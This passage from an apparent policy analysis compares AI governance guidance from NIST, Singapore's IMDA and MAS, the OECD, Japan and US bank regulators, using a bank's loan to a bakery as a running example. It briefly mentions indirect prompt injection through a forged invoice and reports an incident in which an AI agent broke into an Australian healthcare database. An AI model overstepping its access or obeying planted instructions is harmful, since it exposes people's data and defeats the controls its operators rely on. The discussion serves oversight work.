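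The criticism is right that the three loops describe who can intervene in a decision but leave out what the system can do. Suppose the bank has two agents that work without human oversight, one that can only read the bakery's accounts and one that can also release money. Both are out of the loop, but a forged invoice could cost the bank $20,000 only if it reached the second. The matrix might expose the difference if the bank thought carefully about severity, but it would not lead the bank to the simplest remedy, removing the second agent's access to payments.

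Osmond and Jego's criticism is, however, unfair as a judgement on Singapore's guidance. Their March 2026 article cites only the 2020 text, although Singapore had issued its framework for AI agents in January, with advice on limiting the tools and data that agents can use. They also read too much into "full control". PDPC meant that no human could override the decision, not that the machine has free will. It used the loops to classify oversight, not to define autonomy. Osmond and Jego also object to describing AI in human terms such as planning, but their proposed definition has agents "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

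The loops are still useful for deciding whether an officer should approve the bakery's loan, but they are a poor guide to which of the bank's systems an agent should be able to access.

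## Adding generative AI to existing guidance, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eight weeks later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which it had drafted before the release. Over the next two years, authorities adapted their guidance to generative AI. NIST and Singapore wrote companion documents, the OECD amended its existing text, and Japan merged several older guidelines into one.

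### Assumptions that no longer held

Earlier guidance was written for AI with a bounded task, but the bank's staff can ask a language model about anything from the bakery's accounts to tax law, and they will find uses that nobody approved. Singapore's matrix of likelihood and severity gives a different rating for each use. Reuel and Undheim distinguish risks that depend on where people use a model from risks that cut across every industry. A bank can assess its own uses but can do little about the cross-industry risks.

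*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST, 2024) lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST warned that some are hard to estimate because the uses, inputs and outputs vary so much. It also pointed to "algorithmic monocultures", in which many firms rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. If every local bank used the same model to read accounts, a bakery whose accounts it misread could be refused a loan by all of them, even though each bank had followed its own procedures.

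Invented facts undermine validation. NIST calls them confabulations, partly because "hallucination" suggests a human mind. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, so the same process produces true and false sentences, and both can sound equally confident. Suppose 2% of the bank's summaries contain a false figure. An auditor who compares 50 summaries with the original accounts has a 36% chance of finding no errors, and would need to check 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Someone has to make each comparison by hand, whereas defaults provide evidence about the credit score with little extra work.

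Explanations from language models are also less reliable. FEAT calls for firms to explain decisions on request. A clerk can work out the explanation from the credit formula, but a language model can invent a plausible one, and NIST warned that this may lead people to trust the output more.

The bank also can't inspect the model. Few organisations can afford to train a large one, so many products depend on a small number of models. NIST noted that it may be hard to trace a fault to any one component. Suppliers' test results, which American regulators recommended in 2011, still help, but NIST pointed out that commonly used test datasets can contain errors.

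Finally, the credit score was built from the bank's loan records, while a language model is trained on text that other people wrote. Most developers don't disclose their sources, and models sometimes reproduce passages they have memorised. Earlier guidance mostly addressed whether data were accurate and representative, and barely addressed whether a supplier had the right to use them. Voluntary guidance can't settle a copyright dispute. NIST instead advised organisations to comply with the law and to cover intellectual property in their contracts.

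### NIST's companion document

A NIST profile applies the general 2023 framework, which has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), to a particular technology or setting. The generative AI profile suggests just over 200 actions, each listed under a numbered entry in the framework and tagged with the risks it addresses. A bank could use the profile to set a minimum accuracy for a summarising tool before approving it, include a right to evaluate the supplier in the contract, and plan how to shut the tool down.

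The profile also improves on Singapore's 2020 framework, which excluded companies that were only updating off-the-shelf software. NIST advised organisations to decide which embedded AI tools to leave out of their inventories and to record the exemptions in a policy. An organisation could still exempt everything, but it would have to decide to do so.

The two NIST documents share numbering and definitions, so they fit together well, but neither is complete. The framework has 19 entries under "govern", and the profile lists actions for 15 of them. A manager who read only the profile would miss the entry that makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. NIST explained that the original framework still applies, that a public working group had concentrated on four topics, and that NIST might add the missing entries later.

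NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left speculative ones for future editions. That could have made the profile obsolete quickly, but it did describe indirect prompt injection, the attack in the forged bakery invoice example. Researchers had already demonstrated this attack on applications built around language models, so NIST's profile for generative AI included one of the main risks of agents.

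### Singapore's nine dimensions

On 30 May 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a body it set up to promote AI testing, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. Its nine dimensions are:

1. **Accountability:** developers, deployers and cloud providers share responsibility according to how much control each has.
2. **Data:** developers use trusted sources, and governments clarify how personal data and copyright law apply to training.
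3. **Trusted development and deployment:** developers follow common safety practices and disclose basic facts about their models, as food labels do.
4. **Incident reporting:** companies have a way to report and fix failures.
5. **Testing and assurance:** independent testers work to common standards.
6. **Security:** companies adapt existing security practices and develop new tools, such as filters for malicious prompts.
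7. **Content provenance:** watermarks and cryptographic records help people identify AI output.
8. **Safety and alignment research:** governments cooperate to speed up research.
9. **AI for public good:** people get access to the technology and training to use it.

The 2020 framework covered how an individual company should govern its own systems. Much of the new one sets out work for governments, researchers and the developers of large models. This makes sense, since a bank can't fix a language model that it doesn't control, but it leaves the bank with less to do. Labels for models, similar to food labels, would help the bank compare suppliers only if developers published them.

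The two Singaporean texts therefore overlap less than their titles suggest. The 2024 text is presented as an extension of the earlier framework, and the bank could still use the 2020 matrix to decide whether an officer should check each summary. But the 2020 text assumes that the company can estimate how likely an error is, and the 2024 text largely leaves how to do so to future testing standards.

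### Extending model risk management in Singapore's banks

MAS took a more practical approach to the same problem. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed their AI models, including generative ones, and in December 2024 it published an information paper on the good practices it had seen. These included keeping an inventory of AI, rating each use by its importance, and having independent staff validate the important ones. Most banks were using generative AI cautiously, to help their own employees rather than deal directly with customers, and kept a person in the loop.

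In the terms of gradual institutional change, this was mostly conversion, because MAS encouraged banks to apply the model risk management they had built for credit scores and similar tools to language models. MAS's paper described practices without requiring them, although banks tend to pay attention to what their supervisor praises. In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines that would turn many of these practices into supervisory expectations for all financial firms.

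### The OECD's amendments

On 8 November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, replacing "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones and adding content to the list of outputs. The new wording fits language models much better, because nobody writes down all of their objectives. The European Union adopted almost the same definition in the AI Act.

In May 2024 the OECD also amended the principles. It added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, addressed false information that AI amplifies, and called for cooperation along the supply chain. A reader has only one text to consult, but it is still very general. The bank would learn that it should manage risks with its supplier, but not how to do so.

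Amending a text also leaves existing copies of it unchanged. NIST had adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's old one and an international standard from ISO and IEC, two standards bodies, and its 2023 framework still carried that definition after the OECD had revised its own. Japan's current guidelines, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), give their own definition and also print the ISO/IEC and OECD definitions for reference.

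| Definition of an AI system | Who sets the objectives? | Is content a listed output? | Must the software learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD, 2019** | Humans | No | No |
| **NIST, 2023** | Not specified | No | No |
| **ISO/IEC, as Japan quotes it** | Humans | Yes | No |
| **OECD, 2023** | Humans or the system's design and data, since objectives can be implicit | Yes | No |
| **Japan, version 1.2** | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

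The last column makes the most practical difference. If the bank also uses software that rejects applications according to rules an expert wrote by hand, that software could be an AI system under the OECD's definition, since software can draw inferences from written rules. It would not be one under Japan's guidelines, because it has no learning function. A bank operating in several countries might therefore need to keep two lists. Nobody will prosecute it for choosing the wrong one, so the result is mostly wasted effort, but the disagreement could matter more if a customer or supervisor adopts one of the definitions.

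### Japan's merger

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Japan had accumulated three sets of AI guidelines: one on research and development from July 2017, one on using AI from August 2019, and one on governance, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022. That ministry wrote the first two, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wrote the third. On 19 April 2024 the two ministries replaced all three with a single document for businesses to use "instead of the existing guidelines". They kept Japan's broad Social Principles of 2019 as its foundation.

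This is displacement, which the theory of gradual change does not predict when each agency controls its own text. The ministries managed it partly because they shared ownership of the result. Joint ownership may have slowed changes to the American bank guidance, but it didn't slow later changes in Japan. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), a law firm, listed version 1.01 in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025, and version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. The ministries had less to lose from a mistake, since no examiner enforces their guidelines, but they had also publicly committed to a "living document".

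The merged text divides companies into developers, providers and business users. In the loan example, the company that trains the language model is the developer, the software firm that builds it into a product is the provider, and the bank is the business user. A company is both a developer and a provider if it fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains the model further for a particular purpose, and then provides the resulting system (Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, 2026). Version 1.2 defined training as changing a model's parameters, so pasting the bakery's accounts into a prompt doesn't count as training.

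The government kept adding guidelines after the merger. In May 2025 it adopted separate ones for its own purchases and use of generative AI, and revised them in June 2026, as Digital Watch reported in *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026). In December 2025 it issued another guideline under a new law promoting AI. The merged document is layered too, because the ministries added an appendix of precautions for reading their 2018 guidelines on AI contracts instead of rewriting those guidelines.

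The cross-references are also out of date. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists the April 2018 edition of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework among its main references, although NIST was already using version 2.0 for its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. It also lists NIST's 2023 AI framework but not the generative profile. A company that followed the list would find NIST's older guidance. These are small faults in a document that is otherwise easier to use than three separate ones.

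### How long each response took

The delays in the table run from ChatGPT's release to publication, rounded to the nearest month.

| Text | Method | Published | Delay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD definition** | Amendment | 8 November 2023 | 11 months | Japan's 2026 guidelines cite it |
| **Japan's guidelines** | Merger | 19 April 2024 | 17 months | Version 1.2 covers agents |
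| **OECD principles** | Amendment | 3 May 2024 | 17 months | The 2024 text is more general than the others |
| **Singapore's generative framework** | Companion | 30 May 2024 | 18 months | A separate framework covers agents |
| **NIST's profile** | Companion | 26 July 2024 | 20 months | NIST is working on agents separately |
| **MAS's information paper** | Review of banks' practice | 5 December 2024 | 24 months | MAS has proposed fuller guidelines |

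The method seems to have made little difference to speed. The fastest response was a change to a definition, but the three longer documents, from Japan, Singapore and NIST, appeared within about three months of one another. Merging three texts took no longer than writing a companion document. Some authorities began work earlier than these dates suggest. Singapore had published a discussion paper on generative AI in June 2023 and a draft of its framework in January 2024.

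The voluntary texts had no clear lead over legislation in publication, which weakens the pacing argument for soft law. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, before any of those three documents came out, although its rules for general-purpose models didn't start to apply until August 2025. The advantage of the voluntary texts therefore depended on companies acting on them before they had to. A legislature that wasn't already working on a law when ChatGPT arrived would probably have been much slower.

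NIST published its companion to the framework when it did because President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave it 270 days to write one. It published on the last day. This is further evidence that a fixed date makes authors act, as it did with the currency code.

There is less evidence that organisations use the guidance. Japan's guidelines include a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report publicly on how they follow the code. Twenty-five had done so by March 2026, including nine from Japan. The reports are a sign that some companies take the code seriously, but 25 is few for a worldwide scheme, and the organisations write the reports themselves.

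### Who answers for a false figure

Suppose the language model reports a turnover figure for the bakery that appears nowhere in the bakery's accounts, and the bank relies on it. The table below compares what each text provides for this case.

| Text | Who is answerable? | What control might catch it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST's profile** | Whoever the organisation assigns | A minimum standard before approval | The organisation, or evaluators it invites |
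| **Singapore's generative framework** | Developer, deployer and cloud provider, by degree of control | Testing before and after release | Independent testers, where they exist |
| **OECD principles** | Each company, according to its role | Nothing specific | Nobody |
| **Japan's guidelines** | The bank, for deciding to use the output | Human judgement when the output helps to evaluate a person or group | The company itself, with a checklist |
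| **MAS's information paper** | The bank | Testing and human review | The bank's validators, and MAS in the banks it reviewed |

These answers are compatible, and each leaves the bank with some responsibility, as FEAT does for suppliers' models. The Japanese answer is the most specific because the ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) sets out the duties of each kind of company. The business user should understand how accurate the output is before relying on it, and the provider should explain the system's limits and foreseeable risks. NIST left organisations to work out which of its actions apply to them. This is flexible, but it makes it easier for two companies to each assume that the other is dealing with a problem.

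None of the texts lets the bank recover its money from the developer, so it would need a contract to do that. NIST suggested contract terms on quality, security and ownership, and Singapore's guidance endorsed developers' promises to cover copyright claims against their customers. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but the bakery, if it used the same model to write its business plan, would have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

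The final column is the weakest. Generative AI made independent checking more important because companies can no longer inspect the systems they depend on, yet of the bodies that issued these texts, only MAS had examined firms' practices first.

### Agents and the state of the texts in 2026

President Trump revoked the executive order behind NIST's profile in January 2025. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change, among other things, from the main framework. The profile's 12 risks include two related topics, information integrity and environmental impacts. Voluntary guidance is easy to revise for political as well as technical reasons.

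The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence" (SI). A NIST web page updated on 30 September 2026 uses both terms, listing contact details for an "SI Standards Team" and an "AI RMF Team" (NIST, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order introducing the new term left the legal definition unchanged. The new name therefore shouldn't alter what the guidance covers, though it may confuse people who search for the guidance.

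For agents, NIST started with standards instead of another companion. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February 2026, set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on security by 9 March and on identity by 2 April, and promised guidelines in the months ahead. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and permissions. Work on identity could help the bank's payment system tell the agent apart from the loan officer and refuse to release money on the agent's word alone.

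Technical standards of this kind take time to agree on, but software can enforce them, unlike principles. The bank's customers and regulators may also come to require them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early because the standards could influence procurement and supervision. NIST is separately planning a profile to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, use agents with more confidence.

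Japan edited its existing guidelines. Version 1.2, released three years after Auto-GPT, defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a specific goal. The new version covers unintended actions, new routes for attackers and the difficulty of controlling complex systems, according to the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter. Its precautions include building in human judgement and giving an agent only the access it needs. At the bank, the second precaution would keep an agent that reads accounts away from the payment system.

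The Japanese ministries' definition of "agentic AI" may cause trouble abroad. In a footnote, they reserved the term for systems that use several agents, while American bank regulators and many companies use it more loosely. In Japan, the bank's single loan agent would be an "AI agent" but not "agentic AI". Singapore, which had no merged document to edit, wrote a third framework.

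## Singapore's guidance on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Andre Low, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked how the government planned to regulate AI agents. In a written answer on 14 October 2025, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied that existing guidelines and regulations applied because many of the risks extended existing ones. This was conversion, which means applying an unchanged text to something new. The ministry added that it was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to systems with more autonomy. On 22 January 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, an example of layering, which means adding new guidance to what already exists.

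The government has kept both approaches. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database, MPs asked in October 2026 how well Singapore's systems would withstand agents. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How answered that existing guidelines and regulations applied and that the government was reviewing how to adapt them, according to Elysia Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026). The ministry had described the review to Low in almost the same words a year earlier. Ministries often reuse wording, so this is only weak evidence that the new framework hadn't settled how the older texts should change.

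### What IMDA recommended

At its launch the framework had four dimensions, which Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described as follows:

1. **Assessing and bounding the risks upfront.** A company chooses suitable tasks for agents and limits their autonomy, tools and data.
2. **Making humans meaningfully accountable.** It defines significant checkpoints at which a person must approve what the agent does.
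3. **Technical controls and processes.** It runs baseline tests and restricts the agent to services on an approved list.
4. **End-user responsibility.** It tells users about the agent and trains them.

Most of this has a precedent in the 2020 framework. The main change is that a company starts by limiting what an agent can access, the kind of control Osmond and Jego wanted regulators to focus on.

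IMDA also changed its guidance on where human approval belongs. The 2020 matrix placed a whole system in one of three loops, but an agent takes many steps, some harmless and some not. The bank's agent could ask the baker for missing papers on its own, then stop for approval before releasing money. In a written answer on 6 May 2026, MDDI said companies should not allow "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review, and should tell users upfront that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can see.

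The advice on human approval and testing is less solid. Human approval is vulnerable to automation bias, as IMDA warned. Testing depends on methods that didn't exist yet. When IMDA launched the framework, it had a starter kit for testing applications built on language models but was still developing guidelines for testing agents. A month later, on 25 February, MDDI told parliament that testing standards were still developing. A company that wanted to test its agent therefore had to decide largely for itself what a good result was.

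The framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, as Conventus Law noted. The Cyber Security Agency had already added another layer in October 2025, when it published an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems, according to Computer Weekly.

### The financial regulator's route

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) moved more slowly, but it supervises the firms it advises. On 13 November 2025 it proposed AI risk management guidelines setting out its "supervisory expectations" for all financial institutions, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025).

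The law firm Hogan Lovells summarised the draft in *From principles to practice*. Under the draft, an institution's board and senior managers are responsible for AI risk. The institution keeps an inventory of its uses of AI and rates each one on impact (the consequences if the system fails), complexity, and reliance (which includes how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it). The rating determines how strict the controls should be.

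The bank that lends to the bakery would have separate entries for its credit score, its tool for summarising accounts and its agent. The score and the agent have a similar impact because both can lead to the same bad $20,000 loan. But an officer decides after seeing the score, whereas the agent pays out by itself, so the agent rates higher on reliance and needs tighter controls. This method needs no separate rule for agents because the bank already measures autonomy.

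MAS guidelines aren't law and ignoring them isn't an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's record of following them when it judges how risky the firm is. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that sells advice on AI governance, expects MAS to examine the subject in routine inspections. That expectation is still reasonable, since MAS had already reviewed selected banks' AI in 2024.

MAS published a toolkit on 20 March 2026, before it had finished the guidelines. The toolkit came from Project MindForge, which MAS began in 2023 to study generative AI with the industry. A consortium of 24, including banks, insurers and capital market firms, wrote the toolkit with MAS. Its handbook covers traditional, generative and agentic AI and has 17 recommendations, called considerations, each with practices for implementing it. Its four sections match the four areas of the draft guidelines. Firms had waited more than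 three years for tools to apply MAS's FEAT principles of 2018, but they got this handbook 201 days before the final guidelines, when the text could still change.

Four days after the toolkit, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

On 3 July MAS proposed a framework of safeguards specifically for AI agents. Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS developed the proposal with firms under BuildFin.ai, a programme for deploying AI responsibly in finance. CNA reported in *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) that agents used in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task.

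Checking an action before it happens suits agents better than most older controls do. Outcomes analysis, for example, would find a bad loan only two years later. At the bank, separate software could hold the agent's payment instruction and release it only if the amount is under the limit, the account belongs to the bakery and the agent hasn't just read an unverified file. Unlike a human reviewer, the software would check as carefully after two hundred correct files as it did at the start. But it catches only the problems its developers anticipated, so a false turnover figure in an otherwise normal application would still get through.

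MAS issued the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations: clear accountability for oversight, management of risks throughout a system's life, management of risks from other companies' AI, and measures in proportion to the risk. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Benicia Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026).

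MAS intended the draft guidelines to complement the 2018 FEAT principles, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the consultation. The MindForge handbook explicitly builds on the same principles. The division of work between FEAT and the guidelines makes sense because FEAT includes principles on a customer's right to query a decision and appeal, while the guidelines mostly concern what happens inside the institution.

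### How long MAS took

The dates below come from the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

| Step | Date | Days since the consultation opened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation opens | 13 November 2025 | 0 |
| Consultation closes | 31 January 2026 | 79 |
| MAS publishes the MindForge toolkit | 20 March 2026 | 127 |
| MAS issues the final guidelines | 7 October 2026 | 328 |
| Expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect | 7 October 2027 | 693 |
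| Expectations on life cycle controls and capability take effect | 7 October 2028 | 1,059 |

MAS turned its draft into a final text quickly, in 328 days, but the transition is slower. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines*, while the final version gives institutions up to two years for the last two sections.

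Those two sections matter most for agents. In the draft, human oversight, testing, access controls and the management of suppliers' AI were all life cycle controls. A bank therefore has until October 2028 to meet MAS's expectations on the measures that could stop a wrong payment. That is five and a half years after Auto-GPT appeared, and more than three years after the agents that office workers now use began to spread. The order is defensible, since a bank can't control systems it hasn't listed and rated, and a careful bank will start before the deadline. But the long preparation time weakens the claim that soft law is fast, because a regulator that wants firms to take its guidance seriously has to give them time to prepare, much as a legislature does.

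More specific guidance on agents could take even longer. If MAS opened its next consultation on 1 January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would publish the guidance in late November 2027, and a one-year transition would end in late November 2028. MAS could shorten the process by keeping to principles that already apply to agents, or by issuing the July safeguards as good practice with no transition period.

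IMDA's framework came out 34 months after Auto-GPT, and companies could use it as soon as it was published. But nobody set a date by which they should, and IMDA asked for case studies instead of reports, so the second response lag, from publication to use by companies, has no clear end.

### Ten texts for one agent

By October 2026 a Singaporean bank with a lending agent had at least ten texts to consider. Four dated from before 2025: the FEAT principles, the 2020 framework, the 2024 framework for generative AI and MAS's information paper on how banks manage AI models. IMDA also has voluntary transparency guidelines for chatbots, which MDDI called a baseline for explaining what a chatbot can do, its limits and its safeguards. The other five are newer:

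| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber Security Agency's addendum** | October 2025 | Voluntary |
| **IMDA's framework for agents** | 22 January 2026 | Voluntary |
| **MindForge toolkit** | 20 March 2026 | Non-binding handbook and case studies |
| **Association of Banks' handbook** | 24 March 2026 | Industry best practice |
| **MAS's guidelines** | 7 October 2026 | Supervisory expectations, in effect from October 2027 |

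MAS's July proposal on agents would be an eleventh document if it became final. So many documents could easily conflict, most likely over the definition of an agent, the amount of human oversight and responsibility for a supplier's AI.

The definition of an agent causes little trouble. IMDA's framework concerns agents that can independently plan, reason and act to achieve a user's objectives. MAS's guidelines cover every form of AI, so a bank unsure whether its loan software is an agent still has to list and rate it. Outside finance, a company has to decide which of the three model frameworks to use, but a wrong choice does little harm because all three remain available. The overlap between documents is mostly a nuisance. For example, if a bank's chatbot can also change a customer's address, IMDA's chatbot guidelines and its agent framework both recommend a notice to customers, with slightly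 different contents, but one notice can meet both.

The 2020 framework and the principle that MDDI stated in May are harder to reconcile on human oversight. The framework accepted that a person can't approve every decision in high-speed trading. But if a bank replaced its trading model with an agent that reads the news and places the same trades, the May principle would mean that a person should review each trade first, because a completed trade is irreversible. That would make fast trading impossible. Stricter treatment may be right, since agents are less predictable than older models and can follow hidden instructions. But the harm from a bad trade is the same in both cases, and a firm that can describe its system either way has a reason to choose the older category.

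A milder form of the problem affects the bakery's loan. Under MAS's proportionate approach, the bank might rate $20,000 loans as minor and let the agent pay them out, with an officer reviewing a sample later. Under MDDI's principle, whether an officer must approve the payment first depends on whether it counts as irreversible. The bank can demand the money back, but the baker may have already spent it. The bank can satisfy both texts by requiring approval first, but it can't tell from them whether it has to.

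The 2024 framework divides responsibility for suppliers' AI among developers, deployers and cloud providers. But MAS expects a financial institution to answer for all the AI in the services it delivers, including AI that another company develops, operates or provides, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The two are consistent if MAS is describing whom it will hold accountable when something goes wrong, and the 2024 framework is describing how companies should divide the work and the cost.

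Neither text deals well with an agent that belongs to the customer. Suppose the baker gives the bakery's account login to a personal AI agent that the bank didn't provide, and the agent pays the wrong supplier. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that in November 2026 MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents their login details because there weren't enough safeguards to ensure that the agents would act safely and follow instructions. The warning came 43 days after MAS issued its guidelines. The advice was sensible, but it leaves customers like the baker responsible for taking the precaution.

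### The argument over leaving it voluntary

Singapore's government has a reasoned case for its approach. MDDI told parliament on 7 July 2026 that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may do and whether existing measures work. Existing law covers many of the risks. Employers that use AI to hire will still have to follow the Workplace Fairness Act when it takes effect, and the police can act against AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms Act. Guidelines complement these laws and, though they may not be "for compliance at the outset", give regulators feedback for later policies.

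The strongest point in this case is that laws about outcomes don't depend on the technology. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a manager, a score or an agent chose the candidate, so the law is less likely to become outdated than a text written for one kind of AI. There is also good reason to add new duties slowly. The minister, Josephine Teo, said in July that the errors and safety problems of agents were "honestly not completely well understood", as Young (2026) reported in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*. A statute passed before they are better understood might fix the wrong categories in law for years. The government has not refused to legislate, and Parliament passed an amendment against the misuse of digitally generated content about election candidates.

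The main criticism is that soft regulation is itself a choice that favours the companies in the market, rather than a neutral position from which a government can watch and learn. While the government gathers feedback, each company decides how carefully to check its agents and keeps what it saves by checking less. Much of the harm from errors falls on other people. If the bank's agent confuses the bakery with a bankrupt firm of the same name, the baker loses the loan. The people who might be harmed also have less influence over the guidance. Firms helped to write the MindForge toolkit and MAS's proposed safeguards, and IMDA took feedback from private organisations as well as government agencies.

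Supporters can reply that firms know how their agents fail, that a regulator writing alone would probably produce worse advice, and that the baker is already protected because the bank remains legally accountable and FEAT supports an appeal. These replies are fair, but the last assumes that the baker can find out what happened, when the bank holds the agent's records and the baker sees a refusal letter. A binding duty to keep records or have a person review refusals would help produce the evidence that laws about outcomes depend on. Alex Yeo, an MP, asked in July whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI answered with the existing laws and didn't directly address that part of the question.

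The government is least convincing about when it would change course. In May, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would monitor them and adjust the framework. In August, another MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked whether requirements for high-consequence uses would become mandatory. MDDI referred him to its July answer, which gives factors but no thresholds. If voluntary guidelines are a way of gathering evidence, the government should be able to say what evidence would show they had failed, such as a number of serious incidents or a survey finding that most companies with agents had no checkpoints. A trigger chosen early might measure the wrong thing, but the government could revise it as easily as it revises the guidance.

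This criticism is much stronger outside finance. In February, Cai asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with its framework, and it replied by discussing immature testing standards and practical support. MAS, by contrast, can visit a bank and ask for its inventory. The financial industry broadly accepted the idea. In a response dated 30 January 2026, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association wrote that it strongly supported MAS's objective, and MAS reported strong support for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. This support could mean that the guidelines are well designed or that firms don't expect them to cost much.

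People in finance disagree about how far agents should act alone. Ravi Menon, who headed MAS when it published FEAT, said in November that banks and wealth managers must curb agents' autonomy over clients' money, and asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. Minister of State Alvin Tan said that guardrails should be proportionate to risk, according to Tan Nai Lun's *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026). Menon's comparison is close to the FEAT principle that AI-driven decisions should meet at least the standards that apply to human ones. If anything, agents should have tighter boundaries than a human manager, because a bank can run hundreds of copies of one agent, and they will tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

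MAS's method could give Menon what he wants if banks rate their agents' risk honestly. But each bank rates its own agents, and a low rating means fewer controls and lower costs. American investment banks were in a similar position after 2004, when the SEC let them calculate their capital needs with their own models and then hesitated to press them. From October 2027, MAS's examiners will be able to cite the guidelines when a bank's rating looks too low, and the guidelines' effect will depend on how often they do.

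## American bank guidance and the exclusion of generative and agentic AI, 2026

Under SR 11-7, the 2011 model risk guidance, American bank examiners could ask a bank for its model inventory and validation reports, which is much of what MAS's examiners will get in October 2027. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. In November one of them, the OCC, gave its examiners a separate guide to those systems.

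### Stretching the 2011 guidance

Regulators applied SR 11-7 more widely after 2011. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), and in April 2021 the agencies issued a statement on model risk in the software banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. In 2025 the OCC loosened its reading of the guidance, telling community banks that it did not require them to validate models every year.

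The old guidance applied to machine learning with little adjustment. A credit score that learned its patterns from hundreds of variables still turns data into a quantitative estimate, and a bank can still compare its predictions with defaults. Conceptual soundness was harder to show, because nobody can easily justify each of thousands of learned weights. In the 2026 text, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, where examining the theory is impractical. They say the revision reflects supervisory experience, so examiners and banks had probably worked out these approaches while applying the old text to newer models.

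Language models fitted SR 11-7's definition of a model less well. Since they predict the next word, a determined validator could call one a quantitative method. But the bank uses the summary of the bakery's accounts, and a summary isn't a quantitative estimate. Some banks seem to have applied SR 11-7 anyway. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, rigid application to language models caused uncertainty about compliance and slowed careful deployment. The exclusion is also weak evidence of this, since the agencies had less reason to exclude systems that nobody was treating as models. Neither source shows how many banks did this or what their validators checked. Examination findings are confidential, and the American agencies published nothing like MAS's 2024 paper on what it saw inside banks.

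### What changed on 17 April

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew four older documents, including its handbook booklet on model risk.

The definition of a model became narrower. The quantitative method must now be "complex", and the agencies dropped "mathematical" from the kinds of theory it may apply. They also exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The formula that scored the bakery should still count as a model, because someone estimated its four weights from loan records, although the definition doesn't specify how complex a method must be. A rule that rejects every business less than two years old would not count, even if it rejected more applicants than the formula did.

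The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally leave out smaller banks, unless a bank relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A local bank that lends $20,000 to a bakery could easily be below the threshold. For that bank, the guidance covers neither the credit score nor the AI agent, and the OCC's 1997 advice on examining credit scores no longer applies either.

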